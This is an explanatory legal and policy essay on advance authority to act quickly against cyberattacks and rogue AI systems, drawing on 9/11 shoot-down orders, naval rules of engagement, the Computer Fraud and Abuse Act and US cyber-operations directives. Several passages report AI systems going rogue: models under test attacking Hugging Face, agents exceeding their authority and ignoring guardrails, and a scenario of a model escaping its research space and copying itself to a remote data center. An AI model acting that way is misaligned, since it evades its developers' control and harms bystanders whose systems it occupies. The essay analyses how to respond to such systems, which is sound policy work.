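# Standing legal authority for fast action against cyberattacks, drones and rogue AI systems

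## What a standing authorization is and why speed calls for one

A standing authorization is permission given in advance to take stated actions whenever stated conditions are met, without a new decision from a superior. American law and military orders contain several, covering attacks on troops, operations in foreign computer networks and drones over sensitive sites. They save time because the people closest to a threat can act without first explaining it to a superior. But the superior has to decide in general terms, before knowing the facts, what may be done and to whom. The newest candidate for a standing authorization is action against rogue AI systems, meaning AI systems that act outside the authority of their developer and operator, whether or not anyone can still stop them.

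### The shoot-down order of September 11, 2001

The attacks of September 11, 2001, are an unusually well-documented example of the problems with asking for permission during an attack. Before that day, an order to shoot down a commercial airliner had to come from the president or the defense secretary, according to the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks. Planners assumed that a threatening aircraft would come from abroad, leaving time to identify it and launch fighters.

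United Airlines Flight 93 crashed in a Pennsylvania field at 10:03, after its passengers fought the hijackers. The Northeast Air Defense Sector in Rome, New York, which was directing the fighters over Washington, learned of the hijacking at 10:07. At 10:10 the pilots heard "negative clearance to shoot." Between 10:10 and 10:15 Vice President Cheney, who was in a shelter at the White House and didn't know the plane had crashed, authorized fighters to engage it. He relied on an earlier conversation with President Bush, and called him again at 10:18 to confirm. The staff in Rome received the authorization by instant message at 10:31.

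The sector's commander told the Commission that he did not pass the order on because he was unaware of its ramifications, and two of his officers were unsure what the pilots should do with it. Leaders in Washington believed that the fighters overhead had permission to destroy a hostile aircraft, but the pilots had orders only to identify one. The Commission estimated that United 93, had it flown on, would have reached Washington no earlier than 10:13 and probably before 10:23. Permission therefore reached the sector some 8 to 18 minutes after the plane would have reached Washington.

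An order signed in advance would have supplied the missing permission, but two other obstacles would have remained. Nobody had told the pilots that the threat came from hijacked airliners (the lead pilot was thinking of Russian cruise missiles), and the air defense staff did not know where United 93 was.

The same morning also shows how a fast order can go wrong. At about 10:30 the shelter received reports of another hijacked plane, 5 to 10 miles out, and the vice president again gave the order to take out the aircraft, which turned out to be a medical helicopter. Meanwhile, the condition for shooting had changed as the order passed down the chain of command. A White House officer had relayed permission to engage inbound aircraft if the fighters could verify a hijacking, but the 10:31 message cleared them to shoot down "tracks of interest" that did not respond. Under the changed condition,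 the fighters could have shot down a helicopter just because its radio was broken.

By the end of the month the Pentagon had a standing authorization to shoot down hijacked commercial planes. CNN's *U.S. Military Authorized to Shoot Down Hijacked Commercial Planes* (2001) reported that a senior commander could give the order if the president was out of reach or had no time to decide. The Independent's *USAF 'can shoot down hijacked planes'* named one of the two officers who received this authority, Major General Larry Arnold, who covered 48 states and could use it only as a "last resort."

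### How fast AI-run intrusions move

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out a series of steps on its own. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes one inside the network of an Argentine healthcare organization. Twenty-nine seconds after a firewall or access control blocked its first attempt, the agent switched to another method of attack. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five scrambled passwords from the domain controller, the server that checks logins for the whole network. By comparison, the vice president's order on September 11 took 16 to 21 minutes just to get from the shelter to the air defense staff.

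The Argentine figures describe a single campaign and come from CrowdStrike, a company that sells protection against such attacks. A human attacker was using the agent, so the figures measure the speed of AI-run intrusion in general, not of rogue systems. They are still in line with the company's broader data. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that, across all kinds of criminal intrusion in 2025, intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from one machine to the next.

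Lack of permission may not be what delays defenders. Columbus also gives the times for a September 2026 attack, carried out mostly by AI agents, on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a nonprofit run by volunteers. The institute took 19 minutes to detect the intrusion, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it. Part of that time went on gathering volunteers in one place and drawing up a plan, and a signed authorization would have done little to help the institute.

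An organization also doesn't need special permission to defend its own machines. In August, Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the US Air Force's cyber forces, called for defenses that "move just as fast" as AI-run attacks, ExecutiveGov reported. Most of his program concerns the military's own networks. Permission is a harder question when the machine a defender wants to stop belongs to someone else.

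### Power, delegation, exemption and immunity

People use the word "authority" for four different things, and a draft that supplies one of them can easily leave out another.

A power to act is a government's legal basis for taking an action at all. In August 2003 a member of the 9/11 Commission asked where it was written that the decision to shoot down an aircraft belonged to the president. The staff's preliminary answer, recorded in the commission's declassified *Memorandum for the Record*, was that the authority was "probably not statutory." Two staff members traced it to the president's role as commander in chief, and others expected any document to be among the National Security Council's papers.

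A delegation moves a decision from a higher official to a lower one, within stated limits. An official cannot delegate more power than he has. The staff who wrote the memorandum thought that the 2001 rules of the Joint Chiefs and of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, taken together, may have let commanders below the defense secretary order a shoot-down, depending on how they interpreted events. If so, more than two people could have given the order. But the rules seemed to be written for an attack from offshore, and officers that morning were unsure what they were allowed to do. At 10:11 the western air defense sector asked which rules of engagement applied, and at 10:16 it was told that peacetime rules still did. By the staff's estimate, NORAD's commander did not have clear shoot-down authority until 10:46, when the Pentagon raised the national alert level. This reading was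 preliminary, because the staff had not yet seen the transcript of the main conference call, but it suggests that a delegation saves no time if the people who hold it are unsure that they do.

An exemption is a clause that excludes an action from a law that would otherwise forbid it. A general with both power and delegation may still need an exemption if Congress has made the action a crime.

Immunity protects the person who acted from a later lawsuit, without necessarily making the act lawful. Suppose an official deletes files from a hospital's server to stop a program that is running on it. If the official has an exemption from the computer-crime statute, the deletion is not a crime under that statute. If the official has only immunity, the deletion might still be unlawful, but the hospital cannot collect damages from the official. A company with immunity from suit but no exemption could,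 in principle, still be prosecuted.

### The seven parts

Whatever its subject, a complete standing authorization has to answer seven questions.

| Part | What the drafter has to settle |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Which facts must someone find, and with what certainty? |
| Decision-maker | Who makes that finding and gives the order? |
| Permitted actions | What may that person order: watching, disconnecting, deleting, destroying? |
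| Reachable targets | Whose property may the action touch, and in which places? |
| Laws lifted | Which bans would otherwise forbid the action, and for whom do they fall away? |
| Review | Who examines the action afterwards, how soon, and with what power to correct it? |
| Expiry | When does the permission end unless someone renews it? |

The answers depend on one another, because a milder action can safely have a looser trigger and be left to someone of lower rank. When the first hijacking report came in on September 11, General Arnold launched fighters without waiting for approval. He recalled saying, "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later." That order was easy to reverse. The Commission thought it unlikely that NORAD's commanders would have taken the irreversible step of shooting down an airliner on their own.

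Review matters even in the first hour. At 10:42, fighters began taking off from Andrews Air Force Base in Maryland under "weapons free" orders, which let the lead pilot decide whether to shoot. The Secret Service had relayed those orders outside the military chain of command. The Commission found no evidence that NORAD headquarters knew that morning that the planes were flying, and the president and vice president said they had not known either. Two groups of armed fighters were circling Washington under different rules, and no one in charge of either group knew the full situation.

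### The ban on unauthorized access

The law that most needs lifting for action against software is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US statute that makes unauthorized access to computers a crime (section 1030 in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*). Subsection (a)(2) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization, or to exceed one's authorized access, and thereby obtain information from a "protected computer." Subsection (a)(5) makes it a crime to knowingly send a program, code or command and so intentionally cause damage, without authorization, to a protected computer. It also covers anyone who breaks in and recklessly causes damage, or who breaks in and causes both damage and loss.

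A "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, even one outside the United States if its use affects American commerce. In practice, that covers nearly everything connected to the internet. "Damage" is any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Logging in to a stranger's server to look for a runaway AI agent is therefore access, and deleting the agent is damage. Neither offense has an exception for good motives. Intentionally damaging ten or more protected computers within a year carries up to ten years in prison for a first offense, and removing an agent that had spread would quickly pass that number. The owner can also sue if the case meets one of several thresholds, such as a loss of $5,000 in a year.

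Subsection (f) exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a federal, state or local law enforcement agency, or of a US intelligence agency. The Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section and the Congressional Research Service both read this to mean that the offense does not cover such activity at all.

The exception is narrow. It protects only "lawfully authorized" activity, so an agency needs authority to act from another source. It does not cover the armed forces or private companies. It also creates an exception only to this section, not to other laws. A civil suit under the CFAA requires a violation of the section, so an exempt agency is safe from that suit, but it would need a separate defense against a claim under another law.

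### Why a rogue AI system fits the law badly

*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory by the American law firm Alston & Bird, says an agent "can go rogue" when it pursues a legitimate objective but exceeds its intended authority, ignores its guardrails or takes actions that its developer and operator neither anticipated nor authorized. The definition does not require malice. The firm's leading example is the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI models that were being tested. The Argentine agent falls outside this definition because it was doing what its operator wanted.

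Going rogue is also a lower threshold than loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines a scenario of that kind, in which a developer's safety staff fear that a model will soon break out of its secure research space and copy itself to a remote data center. The paper recommends that the US government write response plans with preset "triggers" and decide beforehand which agency does what. A standing authorization that took effect only after full loss of control would, almost by definition, come too late.

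The first legal difficulty is that nobody can arrest, charge or deter an AI system. CFAA crimes depend on what a human knew or intended. The law firm Alston & Bird considers the case simple when a user tells an agent to hack. When a user gives vague instructions to an agent known to be capable of hacking, a court might ask how foreseeable the break-in was. When the agent does something nobody could reasonably have foreseen, criminal intent is hard to prove, and as of July 2026 the firm knew of no criminal case on the question. Civil courts have begun to look to the company behind the agent. Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity over an AI browser that kept entering customers' accounts after Amazon had revoked permission, though the order is on hold pending appeal. But holding someone responsible does not stop a running program, and the developer may be trying to stop it too.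 Subsection (f) helps a little because it covers "protective" as well as investigative activity, so on a plain reading a law enforcement agency would not have to identify a criminal before relying on it.

Ownership is a harder problem because a rogue system may run on servers that belong to a university, a clinic or a cloud company's customer, none of whom did anything wrong. Without the owner's consent, a responder can reach the system only by doing to that bystander what the CFAA forbids. The September 11 order threatened bystanders with far worse harm, since the hijacked aircraft was full of passengers.

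A rogue AI system is also not a state or an armed group, the opponents that military rules mostly address. The 2001 rules quoted in the Commission's memorandum defined a hostile force as a civilian, paramilitary or military force, or terrorists, that had committed a hostile act, shown hostile intent or been declared hostile. Software acting without a human sponsor fits none of these categories. But NORAD's rules for a raised alert level referred to "airborne objects," a term that included missiles and unmanned aircraft. Military drafters had therefore already written rules that applied to an object and what it was doing, regardless of who had sent it.

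## Choosing a trigger: hostile act and hostile intent in military rules

If someone attacks a US warship or is about to, its captain may open fire without asking permission. This authority comes from the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in June 2005 as instruction 3121.01B. Much of the instruction is secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy in response to a freedom-of-information request. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in the Operational Law Handbook, the US Army's reference book for military lawyers, still treated the 2005 edition as current.

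### The definitions

A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that the government has designated for protection. It includes force used directly to stop US forces from carrying out their mission. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force against any of these. An officer at any level may judge whether force is imminent, based on all the facts known to US forces at the time. The instruction adds that "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous."

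The rules don't require a stated percentage of certainty. An appendix on space operations refers to a commander's "reasonable belief," and the sea and air enclosures tell commanders to use their best judgment, drawing on intelligence, the political and military situation and the other side's technology. The Department of Defense has mostly blacked out the examples of threatening behavior in those enclosures, but has left legible a warning that no list of actions will define hostile intent in every case.

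Both triggers depend on who is under attack, and the person who may respond changes with the answer.

| Kind of self-defense | Whom or what it protects | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | The service member and other US forces nearby | The service member, unless the unit commander has limited it |
| Unit | The unit and other US forces nearby | The unit commander, always |
| National | The United States, its forces and, in certain circumstances, American people, property and commercial assets | Unit commanders, on terms that remain secret |
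| Collective | Designated foreign forces, people and property | US forces, once the president or defense secretary has authorized it |

Unit self-defense is a duty as well as a right, and no superior can take it away. A rogue AI that broke into a warship's systems and threatened the crew would trigger that duty. An attack on an American hospital would not trigger it, so a commander who wanted to respond would have to rely on national self-defense, whose conditions are secret.

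Corn, in *Should the best offense ever be a good defense?*, argues that the rules are wrong to give national, unit and individual self-defense the same basis, because service members use force as agents of the state, not as individuals. If he is right, a government has more freedom to decide when its forces may shoot than the phrase "inherent right" suggests.

### Necessity and proportionality

The self-defense rules also limit the response. Force is necessary only while the other side keeps committing hostile acts or showing hostile intent. If a gunboat fires and flees, commanders may pursue it only if it remains a threat. Proportionality here means using enough force to end the threat decisively. That can be more force than the attacker used, but its nature, duration and scope must not exceed what the situation requires. When time allows, forces should warn the other side and let it withdraw,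 although the Operational Law Handbook notes that they don't have to de-escalate.

The time limit would cause trouble with software. Suppose an agent damages a power company's control system, copies itself to a university server and then does nothing for a week. The hostile act is over, but a commander could still argue that the copy shows hostile intent, because "imminent" need not mean "immediate". That argument gets weaker every day the copy sits idle.

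### Conduct and status

The rules avoid this problem for a force or terrorist group that US authorities have formally declared hostile. American units may then attack its members on sight, unless they are surrendering or unable to fight because of wounds or sickness. The Operational Law Handbook explains that the basis for attack "shifts from conduct to status," so a soldier needs to establish only that a person belongs to the declared force.

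Under a conduct trigger, someone must assess behavior before every use of force, which takes time and may let the enemy strike first. Under a status trigger, a higher official makes the hard decision once, in advance, by declaring a force hostile, and the soldier then only has to identify a target as part of that force. The Department of Defense has blacked out the paragraph on who may make the declaration.

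### USS Stark: the crew discounted the threat

On May 17, 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the frigate USS Stark was patrolling international waters in the Persian Gulf. At 8 p.m. a US radar plane warned it of an approaching Iraqi Mirage fighter, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. About an hour later the fighter hit the ship with two Exocet missiles. The attack killed 37 sailors and wounded 21, by the Navy's count (Crane 2019, *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*).

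The Navy inquiry led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp (Department of the Navy 2018, redacted) found that the crew had tracked the fighter continuously. It turned toward the ship at thirty miles, and the first missile struck less than five minutes later. The officer in charge of the ship's defenses had assumed that the plane would pass no closer than 11 nautical miles, and his team was getting ready to collect data for a routine report. He gave "little or no credence" to the possibility of an attack, although that type of aircraft could fire an Exocet from about 38 nautical miles. The weapons control officer's post was empty, the decoy launchers were armed only seconds before impact, and the Stark never fired.

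Sharp concluded that proper use of the combat system could have met hostile intent "without requiring the ship to absorb the first hit." He did not blame the trigger. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quoted that finding and reported that investigators charged the captain, Glenn Brindel, with "laxness." The rules already let Brindel act on a threat, but nobody on watch had judged the fighter to be one.

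The Pentagon revised the rules anyway. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the change a year later in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The new rules clarified commanders' authority to act on hostile intent and stressed that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. In September 1987 the United States also reissued a notice requiring pilots in the region to be ready to identify themselves and state their intentions by radio. Aircraft that failed to answer might be at risk.

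In April 1988 President Reagan also widened the list of ships that the Navy could protect. *The Fog of War* (Cox 2018) explains that, until then, American ships could only maneuver to deter an Iranian attack on a neutral merchant ship, and could fire only to protect themselves. Reagan let them engage Iranian warships that were attacking neutral shipping, but they still could not retaliate after an attack had ended.

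### USS Vincennes: the crew assumed the threat

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian small boats in the Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and military jets used. The Airbus was in the air for seven minutes. The cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide how to respond, and he shot the plane down, killing 290 people.

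Several signs wrongly suggested that the plane was hostile. It had taken off 27 minutes late and was three or four miles off the center line of its air corridor. A crew member picked up an identification code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, possibly from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, and announced an F-14. In the last half-minute before the order to fire, the watch reported that the plane was descending, as an attacker might, but later analysis of the ship's data contradicted this. The plane also did not answer repeated radio challenges.

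Crowe judged that none of the crew's mistakes was critical, including misidentifying the aircraft as an F-14. Before anyone saw the code, the team had labeled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile," and he thought the label alone would probably have led to the same result. Crowe wrote that Rogers had "every right" to suspect that the plane had come to join the fight until proven otherwise. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe told reporters that Rogers never got clear evidence that it had not.

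This reverses the trigger. The definition of hostile intent requires someone to find a threat, but the label required someone to rule one out in less than five minutes. The airliner was an unlikely attacker in some respects, since it was inside a commercial corridor and one officer on the Vincennes suggested that it might be a commercial flight. Crowe reasonably answered that an attacker might well hide in an air corridor and that the ship was already in a battle. By that reasoning, though, no ordinary behavior could have cleared the plane. A radio reply might have, but the airliner's crew did not give one. On September 11, as the previous section described, a relayed message similarly made failure to respond grounds for shooting.

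The officers also fared differently in the two reviews. Brindel left the Navy after failing to shoot, while Crowe found that Rogers had done "what his nation expected of him." Central Command had censured one member of the Vincennes crew, and the defense secretary had the censure withdrawn. An officer who compared the cases could reasonably conclude that holding fire was riskier for a career than shooting, although two cases do not establish a pattern and the failures on the Stark went well beyond one bad judgment. The incentive to shoot depends on how superiors review the use of a trigger rather than on its wording.

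### How much certainty to demand

Some simple arithmetic shows why no single level of certainty suits every action. Call the probability that an approaching aircraft is attacking *p*. If the captain holds fire, the expected loss is *p* times *L*, the deaths that an attack would cause. If he fires, it is (1 − *p*) times *M*, the deaths that a mistake would cause. Firing costs fewer lives on average only when

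*p* > *M* / (*M* + *L*).

With 290 for *M* and 37 for *L*, *p* has to exceed about 89 percent. This figure is only an illustration, because Rogers did not know how many people were on the plane, and a missile could have killed more than 37 of his crew. A captain may also owe more to his own crew than to strangers, which would lower the threshold.

The numbers can be very different for action against software. Suppose that wrongly disconnecting a server for an hour costs its owner $10,000, and that leaving a real rogue agent connected costs $1 million. Disconnecting makes sense once the probability that the server is running a rogue agent passes about 1 percent. If the responder plans to erase the server instead, and a mistake would destroy records worth $4 million, the threshold rises to 80 percent. A single trigger for both actions would be too strict for disconnecting or too loose for erasing.

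The 2005 rules reflect some of this thinking in their preference for "localized, reversible, temporary effects" in space, where debris and interference can harm uninvolved countries' satellites. Before using force in space, commanders must also consider how well they can see what is happening in orbit.

### Whether "intent" needs a mind

The definition of hostile intent does not require a commander to know what an adversary wants, which would be an awkward requirement to apply to an AI system. The commander judges from the available facts whether there is a threat of imminent force. When Crowe listed the problems Rogers had faced, he named the airfield the plane came from, its course toward the ship, its silence on the radio and the battle already under way. None of them concerned what the airliner's pilot was thinking. On the question of intent, the military trigger therefore suits a rogue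 AI system better than the crimes in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which depend on human intent.

The air rules also allow for cases in which the crew plays no part in the threat. Before using force against an airborne object, a commander should consider whether it is unmanned, hijacked, or derelict, with nobody in control. The Department of Defense refers commanders to a separate instruction for hijacked and derelict objects. A runaway AI agent is somewhat like a derelict aircraft, but it can change its behavior in response to what the defender does.

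Capability alone would be a poor test, because it would have allowed a ship to fire on any Iraqi Mirage that came within Exocet range, including those whose pilots meant only to fly past. By the same reasoning, any AI agent with an internet connection and some hacking skill would be a permanent threat. Under the rules for force inside the United States, someone may count as an imminent threat if they both have the capability to kill or seriously injure and demonstrate an intent to do so. For an AI system, that demonstration would have to come from its conduct, such as writing commands to open a dam's gates or shutting down the safety system that would stop them from opening.

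An AI agent's written reasoning is harder to assess. A model may state a plan there before carrying it out, and a commander judging "all facts and circumstances" could use that record much as he would an intercepted order. But models also write down plans they never act on, and the record can be misleading. It is still evidence of what the system will do next, and a commander can rely on it without settling whether the system "really" wants anything. A drafter could avoid that question by leaving out the word "intent".

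Some parts of the rules do depend on the adversary being human. A warning, for example, can deter a pilot who hears it and wants to survive. An AI agent might ignore a warning or have no way to read it. It would usually be more useful to warn the company running the agent, which might be able to switch it off.

### When a cyber act counts as force

The other half of the definition is a greater obstacle, because both triggers require the use or threat of force, and most computer break-ins amount to neither.

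Under the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, first issued in 2015, a cyber operation probably counts as a use of force if the same effects would count as one when caused by physical means. The manual's examples are causing a nuclear plant to melt down, opening a dam above a populated area, and disabling air traffic control so that planes crash. Crippling a military's logistics systems might also qualify.

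*Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers convened by NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia, uses a similar test. A cyber operation is a use of force when its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that counts as a use of force. The manual lists eight factors that governments are likely to weigh: severity, immediacy, directness, invasiveness, how measurable the effects are, military character, state involvement, and whether the law presumes acts of that kind to be legal. Severity matters most. An operation that kills people or destroys property is clearly a use of force, and one that causes only inconvenience is not.

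Data theft usually falls short of force because nothing breaks and nobody is hurt. Governments have also long spied on one another without treating it as an attack. The *Law of War Manual* groups intrusions made solely to acquire information with traditional intelligence work, and the *Tallinn Manual* says that peacetime spying by computer does not in itself violate international law, although the method used might. By this test, the agent that took five scrambled passwords from the Argentine healthcare organization committed theft, but the same intrusion would look like force if the agent had shut down ventilators and killed patients.

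Between these cases the law is unsettled. Wiping a bank's records may ruin thousands of people without breaking anything physical, and lawyers disagree about whether that could be enough. Another hard case is an intrusion that has done no damage yet but has given the intruder control of something dangerous. Copying a password for a water plant is theft, but it may also be a step toward poisoning the water. It counts as hostile intent only if an attack is imminent, and a commander would need more than the stolen password to show that.

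These tests also grew out of the law governing relations between states. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether a country may use force to defend itself against an attacker with no state behind it.

A standing authorization triggered only by a hostile act or hostile intent would allow action too late to prevent much of what makes a rogue AI system worrying. Such a system could steal credentials, copy itself to rented servers and hide from its developer without using or threatening force. Intervening at that stage would require a lower trigger, and the same reasoning suggests pairing it with milder actions.

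The 2005 rules also covered attacks on military computer networks. In the enclosure on information operations, the Department of Defense left two kinds of response unredacted: finding the source of a hostile act, and affecting "intermediary and adversary systems temporarily and minimally" by means of generally accepted protocols. An intermediary system sits between attacker and victim, and may well belong to a bystander. The rules therefore allowed for interfering with someone else's computer to defend a network, provided that the effect was small and temporary. Most of the text around this passage is blacked out, including whatever it says about who could approve such a response.

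### Force inside the United States

The Standing Rules of Engagement apply abroad, and at home only to defense of the air and sea. A different part of the instruction, the Standing Rules for the Use of Force, covers homeland defense on land and military help to civilian authorities. It would apply to a rogue system running in a data center in Virginia.

The domestic rules are stricter. Force is normally a last resort and should be the minimum necessary, and troops may use deadly force only when lesser means have failed or cannot reasonably be used. Commanders also need the defense secretary's permission to use any weapon or tactic that the rules do not approve, whereas abroad they may use any lawful one that nobody has restricted. Commanders at home would therefore have to ask the secretary before using a cyber tool that the rules did not already approve, and a standing authorization is supposed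 to remove that delay.

One domestic trigger is closer to what someone drafting rules for rogue AI might want. The president may designate public utilities and similar infrastructure as critical if damage to them would create an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Troops on an assigned mission may then use even deadly force when it reasonably appears necessary to prevent sabotage. The trigger depends on the infrastructure and the impending harm to it, regardless of whether the saboteur is a soldier, a criminal or a state, although the drafters plainly had people in mind.

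### Declaring an AI system hostile

A government might instead try to give a rogue system hostile status, so that responders could remove every copy without waiting for each one to misbehave. If a group were running the system, US authorities could declare the group hostile and treat the system as its weapon. A system acting on nobody's behalf falls outside the current definition of a hostile force, so authorities would need a new definition, perhaps modeled on the "airborne objects" in NORAD's rules.

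The new definition would also need a reliable way to identify the target. Soldiers can be recognized by their uniforms, and warships by their flags and hulls. An AI model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and a developer can compute a short fingerprint of the file that holds them. But changing a single number changes the fingerprint, so a retrained or compressed copy would no longer match. Nor would the fingerprint distinguish an unmodified rogue copy of a commercial model from the copies its developer runs, since they all have the same weights. Declaring the model hostile would therefore include the developer's copies, nearly all of which are doing ordinary work for customers.

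The declaration would have to cover particular running copies, linked to the incident by evidence such as the account that launched them, the stolen passwords they use or the server they report to. The developer would often have the best evidence. Because an agent can change accounts and servers, some of the evidence would go out of date within hours, and the list of covered copies would need constant correction.

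By the time responders had gathered such evidence, they would know a good deal about what most of the copies were doing, and a conduct trigger might already cover those. A status trigger would add authority over the idle copies. It would also remove a safeguard, because a responder who wrongly matched a hospital's scheduling agent to the list could delete it without first checking what it was doing.

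## Choosing who decides: US military cyber operations before and after 2018

A warship's captain may fire in self-defense without asking anyone, but for most of the 2010s the head of US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in foreign computer networks, had to consult several other agencies before disrupting an enemy's server. Riskier operations needed the president's approval. In August 2018 President Trump and Congress moved many of those decisions down to the defense secretary. Comparing the two systems is the best available way to judge what delegation achieves in action against software, although much of the evidence is secret.

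### Presidential Policy Directive 20

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), titled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, in October 2012. The Guardian published the top-secret text the next year, after Edward Snowden leaked it. The directive mainly covered operations meant to manipulate, disrupt or destroy computers outside the government's networks. It left agencies free to defend their own networks, or anyone else's with the owner's consent, and it left most spying to existing procedures.

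The president had to approve any operation that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences." These included loss of life, significant retaliation, significant property damage, serious harm to foreign policy and serious economic impact. The head of the agency planning the operation judged how likely such consequences were. With some exceptions, the government also needed the consent of any country where it expected the operation to have effects.

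For other operations, planners had to consult the State, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, among others. Policy disagreements went to an interagency committee, then to the Deputies Committee of the departments' second-ranking officials, and then to the cabinet-level Principals Committee. The directive set no deadline for a decision.

It did contain a small standing authorization. When there was no time to get the president's approval, the defense secretary could order an "Emergency Cyber Action" against an imminent threat or ongoing attack. He had to find that the action was necessary in self-defense to prevent imminent loss of life, or significant damage with lasting national impact to critical infrastructure, essential government functions or a military mission. Ordinary network defense and law enforcement had to be inadequate or too slow. The action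 had to be nonlethal in intent, no larger than necessary and unlikely to have significant consequences. Under further conditions, it could take effect inside the United States. The authorization was not limited to named adversaries.

### Operation Glowing Symphony

Cyber Command formed a task force in 2016 to fight the Islamic State (ISIS) online. Its main operation, Glowing Symphony, was supposed to cripple the network that spread the group's propaganda. An attack on propaganda servers could hardly have met the emergency test, so the operation went through the ordinary process.

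U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation Glowing Symphony*, released with heavy redactions, describes the approval process. Planners sent the concept to partner agencies, briefed State Department and Pentagon officials by video, and held a conference that dealt with some of the agencies' concerns. A targeting board confirmed that ISIS was a valid military target, and the plan then went to the Justice Department. Some agencies still did not concur. Cyber Command's leaders met with them, settled some of the objections, and referred the rest to Defense Secretary Ash Carter. After a series of Deputies and Principals meetings and changes to the plan, Carter let it proceed. The Defense Post dates the approval to November 2016.

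The assessment concludes that the time spent on these objections prevented the command from doing something "as originally designed." The released version redacts what that was and what the objections were. It also omits the dates, so the length of the delay is unknown. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that officials had argued over whether to warn allies, including Germany, before acting against ISIS material on servers in their countries.

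Paperwork added to the delay, because each offensive mission needed an estimate of the intelligence it would gain or lose, a political-military assessment, a legal review and a concept of operations. These were hard to complete for a target that might move the next day. C4ISRNET's *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020) reports that American teams proposed passing fleeting targets to allied partners to act on.

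Carter later complained that intelligence agencies tended to delay or block useful cyber tools because they feared losing sources, according to CyberScoop's *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains in its mission*. He had a point, but so did the agencies, because wiping a server that ISIS trusts destroys a source that can reveal the group's members and plans. An official responsible only for disruption will undervalue that loss, so someone with a wider view has to settle the dispute.

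The assessment is also less critical of the process than accounts of it often suggest. In one passage, Cyber Command says the agencies resolved their differences in a way that kept the timing needed for the desired effect, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint about delay. The assessment also recommends testing the new procedures in future operations "before considering further delegation of authority." Some of the trouble had nothing to do with permission, such as the command's lack of adequate storage for the terabytes of data it took from ISIS servers.

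### What is public about NSPM-13

Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018, as CyberScoop reported in *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations*. He replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), whose text remains classified.

The Defense Department's general counsel, Paul Ney, gave the clearest official description of the memorandum in a March 2020 speech. He said it allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says* reported in 2019 that the federal government's chief information security officer called the new process much quicker and credited it with "operational success." He gave no approval times in the published excerpts, and he worked for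 the White House that had made the change.

The rest has to be inferred, and the best clue is a reporting law from December 2019, printed in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. It requires the secretary to tell the armed services committees within 15 days after the president delegates authority for military cyber operations or the secretary approves a concept of operations under that authority. The notice about a concept of operations must give its military objectives, the planned activities and the countries where they may take place. This suggests that the president makes separate grants of authority and the secretary then approves a general plan under each, since a single permanent permission to hack anyone would not need a list of countries.

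Outsiders also cannot tell whether the president kept the "significant consequences" test, how far down the secretary may delegate his authority, or what happens when an intelligence agency objects.

President Biden's staff reopened the question of who decides. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* summarizes the case for a review, which was that cyber weapons were the only weapons the military could use outside combat without White House approval. In November 2022 CyberScoop reported that Biden was about to approve a revision that left the Pentagon with most of its power. The revision is also classified.

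Trump's second administration then planned its own review. Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* listed NSPM-13 among the policies that officials would re-examine after publishing a national cyber strategy. The strategy came out on March 6, 2026, but by early October no finished rewrite had been publicly reported, though there may be a secret one. In a memo of September 22, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Cyber Command to use its "existing authorities" against foreign threats to elections, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth Issues Memo to Counter Foreign Threats to Elections* (2026). That phrase doesn't indicate a new power, but it would also be accurate if a revised NSPM-13 were already in force.

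Trump's second-term memoranda are numbered in their own series. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026) reported that he signed number 12 in June 2026. Any "NSPM-13" in that series would be a different document from the 2018 one.

### Traditional military activity

Congress made its own changes in the defense act that Trump signed on August 13, 2018. One of them clarified whether secret military cyber operations counted as covert action, which US law defines as government activity meant to influence events abroad while hiding the US role. The president must approve covert action in a written finding and report it to the intelligence committees. "Traditional military activities" are exempt, but lawyers had disagreed about whether the exemption covered a secret hack far from any battlefield.

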